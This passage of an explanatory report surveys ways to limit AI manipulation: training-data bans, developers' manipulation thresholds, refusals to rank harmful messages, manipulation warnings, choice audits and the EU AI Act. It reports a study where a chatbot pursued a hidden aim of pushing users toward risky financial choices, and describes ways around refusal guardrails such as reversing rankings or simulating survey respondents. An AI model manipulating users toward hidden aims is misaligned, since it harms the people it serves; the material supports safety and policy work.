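The most drastic proposal is a legal ban on training models on research in behavioral economics and neuroscience, including material on framing, anchoring, loss aversion and present bias. Skladany, a law professor, calls such bans "datarails" in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. He thinks developers can't foresee every way around a model's guardrails, but they can review a dataset before using it. They would document what they removed and let inspectors see a random sample of the rest. Governments would try to extract the banned material from finished models, and hackers who succeeded in extracting it would earn a bounty.

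A ban would mainly remove textbook knowledge, which is the weakest evidence that a model can exploit anyone. Ordinary writing displays the same biases without naming them. Skladany accepts that a model might discover human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but treats this as a future possibility. Dezfouli and colleagues have already done something similar with a much simpler system, a small network that learned to steer people using only data on people's choices in games.

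Users could also put the banned material back, for example by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's study, giving ChatGPT a single abstract made its choices more loss-averse.

Banning training material about cognitive biases would harm helpful uses. An assistant that knows nothing about present bias is more likely to conclude that a woman who keeps postponing an insurance claim doesn't want the money. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research and for educational tools kept separate from other AI systems, but neither exception would cover an ordinary consumer assistant. A developer could measure the ban's benefit by training two small models, one with the material and one without it, and comparing their forecasts of unpublished experiments. If the forecasts didn't differ much, a model trained under the ban could still predict biases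 such as anchoring, even though it couldn't explain them.

### Thresholds for release

Google has the most explicit rule about manipulation among the leading American developers. In September 2025, it added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for special precautions. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

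The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to develop safeguards, which might include monitoring, account moderation and user verification, and document why the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminals but nothing stronger, because the company expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

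The threshold covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model." Google DeepMind (2026) also says it concerns direct interactions between people and AI. A campaign that uses a model to choose posts for other people to read seems to fall outside this wording, even if the posts do great harm.

The framework also lets the company take rival models into account. If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another one adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

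Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the framework focuses on harmful outcomes. A model that often tried to manipulate people but rarely succeeded could therefore stay below the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, again assesses harmful manipulation and includes independent outside testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none on manipulation.

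OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The revised framework was meant for risks that are measurable, are either sudden or irreversible, and could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

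Most persuasion trials find modest effects that fade, which gives this decision some support. But investigators can find an influence operation only after it has begun, and a campaign that uses a model to rank messages and then posts them elsewhere may leave little evidence in its account.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. It relies more on instructions to the model. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude not to persuade people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This rule applies to Claude's own attempts to persuade, but when a user wants help influencing someone else, such as by ranking messages, Claude has to weigh the likely harm case by case.

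### Refusing to rank or simulate harmful messages

Developers haven't fully solved even the simpler problem of models that write harmful messages. According to FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tested in August 2025 tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics nearly every time they were asked, though less often on clearly harmful topics. In the follow-up, GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse. Google has the most explicit threshold for manipulative ability of the three companies, but its models were not the most likely to refuse.

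Refusals can limit misuse, at least for some requests. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories, although several other leading models argued for them effectively.

A second-order guardrail would also stop a model from ranking or testing harmful messages that someone else wrote. Hewitt and colleagues' anti-vaccine test showed why this might be necessary. In July 2026, two years after that test, Bickley argued that systems may still need protection against the use of AI to rank, optimize or target harmful persuasion. Google's framework contains no such safeguard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage rules forbid influence operations whatever the model's role, but a usage rule is a weaker safeguard than a model that refuses such requests.

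Harmful requests would be hard to recognize because they may look exactly like useful ones. A content moderator might ask which of 90 anti-vaccine posts would do the most damage, to deal with those first. Someone spreading the posts could ask the same question, or ask which posts would most encourage vaccination and read the list from the bottom. Or they could avoid asking for a ranking by having the model simulate survey respondents, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did, and calculating the effects themselves. Each of those simulation requests looks like ordinary survey research, so a guardrail would have to examine the whole series.

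False alarms would be the main drawback of filtering requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests a month to compare persuasive messages, and one in a thousand is harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others would stop 900 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. About 96 percent of the blocked requests would come from legitimate users such as charity workers, advertisers and students.

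Guardrails would block less legitimate work if developers exempted verified researchers and moderators. Developers already run programs that give selected users special access, such as Fairwind, which Google DeepMind describes in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. But a small health charity may find it harder to get approval than a large advertising firm. Guardrails could also disrupt research. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire a model without notice, which makes studies hard to repeat, and adding a filter would have the same effect.

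A hosted service's guardrails don't apply to a model that people run on their own computers. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the Nature paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, predictions from prominent open-weight models also correlated highly with the real effects. Centaur's developers have released its weights, and the small model that Kolluri and colleagues trained on past experiments outperformed GPT-4o. A well-organized campaign could therefore avoid the guardrails altogether. They would mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to set up their own model, which is still useful because that group probably includes many scammers and small campaigns.

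### Warning people during a conversation

The simplest restriction on a conversation is to instruct the model to give only accurate information. Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. This instruction made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A correction afterward also reversed the increase in belief.

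This instruction is easy to add, but whoever deploys the model can leave it out unless the developer builds it in. It also does not cover manipulation that involves no false statements. A surgeon who mentions only the 90 percent survival rate would comply with it, and so would a shop that ticks a box for customers in advance.

A warning to the user could cover some of these cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested one in October 2026 with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After the third reply, one group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and users could open it to see the tactic, the words involved and the possible aim.

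People who got no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who got them. The warnings also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions, from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7. They reduced people's intention to follow its advice too, but this effect was smaller relative to the variation between people. Counting the messages they sent before the notice appeared, people in the group with warnings showed no resistance in about 40 percent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent.

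The effect is large, but the interface's labels came from the chatbot's own record, made before each reply, of which tactic and aim it was going to use. A real interface would lack this record. The researchers also tried having a separate language model detect the tactics from the text alone. Its agreement with two human raters, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.01 and 0.11. The raters' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so an outside tool would have to detect manipulation that even trained people often disagree about.

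Everyone who saw the labels had also read the general warning, so it is also unclear how much the labels contributed. The warning alone might have produced most of the effect. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't test whether a mistaken label would lead people to reject good advice. That would be a serious problem, given how poorly the automatic detector performed. After learning about the manipulation, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less.

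The researchers warn that people may stop noticing repeated alerts, or may assume that having a warning system makes it safe to keep talking. They suggest giving users an easy way to leave and having the model drop its hidden aim when a user objects. A developer that can read a model's plans could also block a manipulative reply before sending it. This would be most useful against manipulation that a model learned by accident, because a company that manipulates its customers on purpose has no reason to install the tool.

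### Auditing what people choose

An auditor can look for a company's influence in its customers' choices without deciding which sentences are manipulative. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, few people noticed that the persuasive chatbot was biased toward sponsored books, but comparing its users' choices with those of the neutral chatbot's users would have revealed the bias.

To run such an audit, a shop would send a random share of its customers to a neutral assistant and record how often they and the other customers chose the options that earn the shop the most. If the neutral group chose them 20 percent of the time, the auditor would need about 6,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rate 2 percentage points higher among the other customers, and a large shop could easily supply that many.

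But averages can hide harm to a few people. Suppose the assistant raises the rate by 40 points among the most vulnerable 2 percent of customers and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall rate rises by only 0.8 points, and the auditor now needs about 40,000 people in each group to detect the change. Separate results for customers in debt, for example, would reveal the problem sooner, but the auditor would then need sensitive information about them.

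A move toward profitable products doesn't prove manipulation either, since the shop may earn more on better products. An auditor could check returns, cancellations and complaints, or ask customers to choose again after they learn which products were sponsored. The shop would lose some sales to the neutral assistant and would have to disclose its profit margins to the auditor. Few companies are likely to volunteer, so such audits would probably need legal backing.

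### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same condition on harm.

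An ordinary cognitive bias is therefore not a protected vulnerability under (b). Almost everyone is susceptible to anchoring, and not because they are old, disabled or poor. Exploiting a bias can still fall under (a). In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explains that manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The guidelines also cover systems that learn such techniques without anyone intending it.

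The table gives a likely reading of four cases. No court has decided any of them.

| Case | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's AI uses an anchor to sell a typical adult a worthless $60 warranty | Unlikely, because the harm is small | No |
| A chatbot invents a deadline to make someone invest their life savings | Probably | Only if it exploits a listed vulnerability |
| A lender's AI finds people in severe debt and offers ruinous loans when they are most likely to accept | Possibly | Probably |
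| A campaign uses a model to choose the most harmful anti-vaccine posts | Unclear, because people see only the posts | Unlikely, unless it targets a listed group |

The requirement of significant harm leaves out many small manipulations, although harm under the Act can build up over time. Skladany complains that the Act permits the compulsion loops that keep people playing video games, as long as the loops don't cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured harms below the Act's threshold, partly because slight harm to many individuals may add up to large harm for society.

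Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By the end of that year, none had announced a fine under either paragraph.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, which they can meet by following the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires signatories to assess and reduce four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, even though OpenAI had just dropped persuasion from its own framework and Anthropic had never set a threshold for it. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes enabling others to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations through persuasion or personalized targeting. This seems broad enough to cover a model that ranks posts for a campaign, which Google's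 threshold does not cover.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations, which apply mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the model's parameters times the number of word fragments in its training text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Centaur is built, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.
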